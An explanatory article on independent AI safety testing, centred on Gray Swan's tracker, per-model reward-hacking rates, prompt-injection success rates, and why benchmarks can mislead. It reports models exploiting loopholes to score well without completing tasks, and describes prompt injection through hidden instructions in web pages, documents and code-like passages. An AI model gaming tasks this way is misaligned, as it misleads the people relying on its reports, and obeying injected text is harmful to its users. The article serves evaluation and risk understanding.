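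The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how far results can differ between tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate across the 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%.

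xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated at a rate of 50.9%, although Arena had named it among the highest-scoring models on the Alignment Index two months earlier. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Arena counts failures in the work that people happen to bring, which may seldom offer a tempting shortcut. Gray Swan's test is about exploiting loopholes. A company that plans to let an agent run its own tests and report the results should worry about the 50.9%, even if the model behaves well in most ordinary sessions.

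*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Even so, an agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks, and one that cheats on 4.1% has a 98% chance. These figures show how risk accumulates, but they don't predict a particular user's risk, because everyday tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the test scenarios.

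Some harms also occur only when someone attacks the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads during a task. Ordinary votes contain almost no information about how well a model resists this, because few visitors to a chat arena try it. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

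Such a result depends on the number of attempts. If all attacks were equally strong and independent, a 94.3% success rate within 15 attempts would mean that about one attack in six succeeded, compared with about one in 650 for Argon. An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts against Argon would then succeed at least once nearly 80% of the time. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, warned that attackers had begun to use long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

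Independent testers also matter, because most public figures on model safety come from the developers' own tests. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it tests. Developers can also test each other's models. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their strongest internal alignment tests on each other's public models, including tests of sycophancy and willingness to support misuse. Both companies published their findings.

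Direct tests can also measure safety poorly. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites earlier research showing that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A more capable model may score higher on such a test because it interprets the questions more accurately, even if it is no less likely to cause harm. A safety team can look for this problem by comparing models of similar capability, or by checking whether a safety score still predicts real incidents after controlling for capability.
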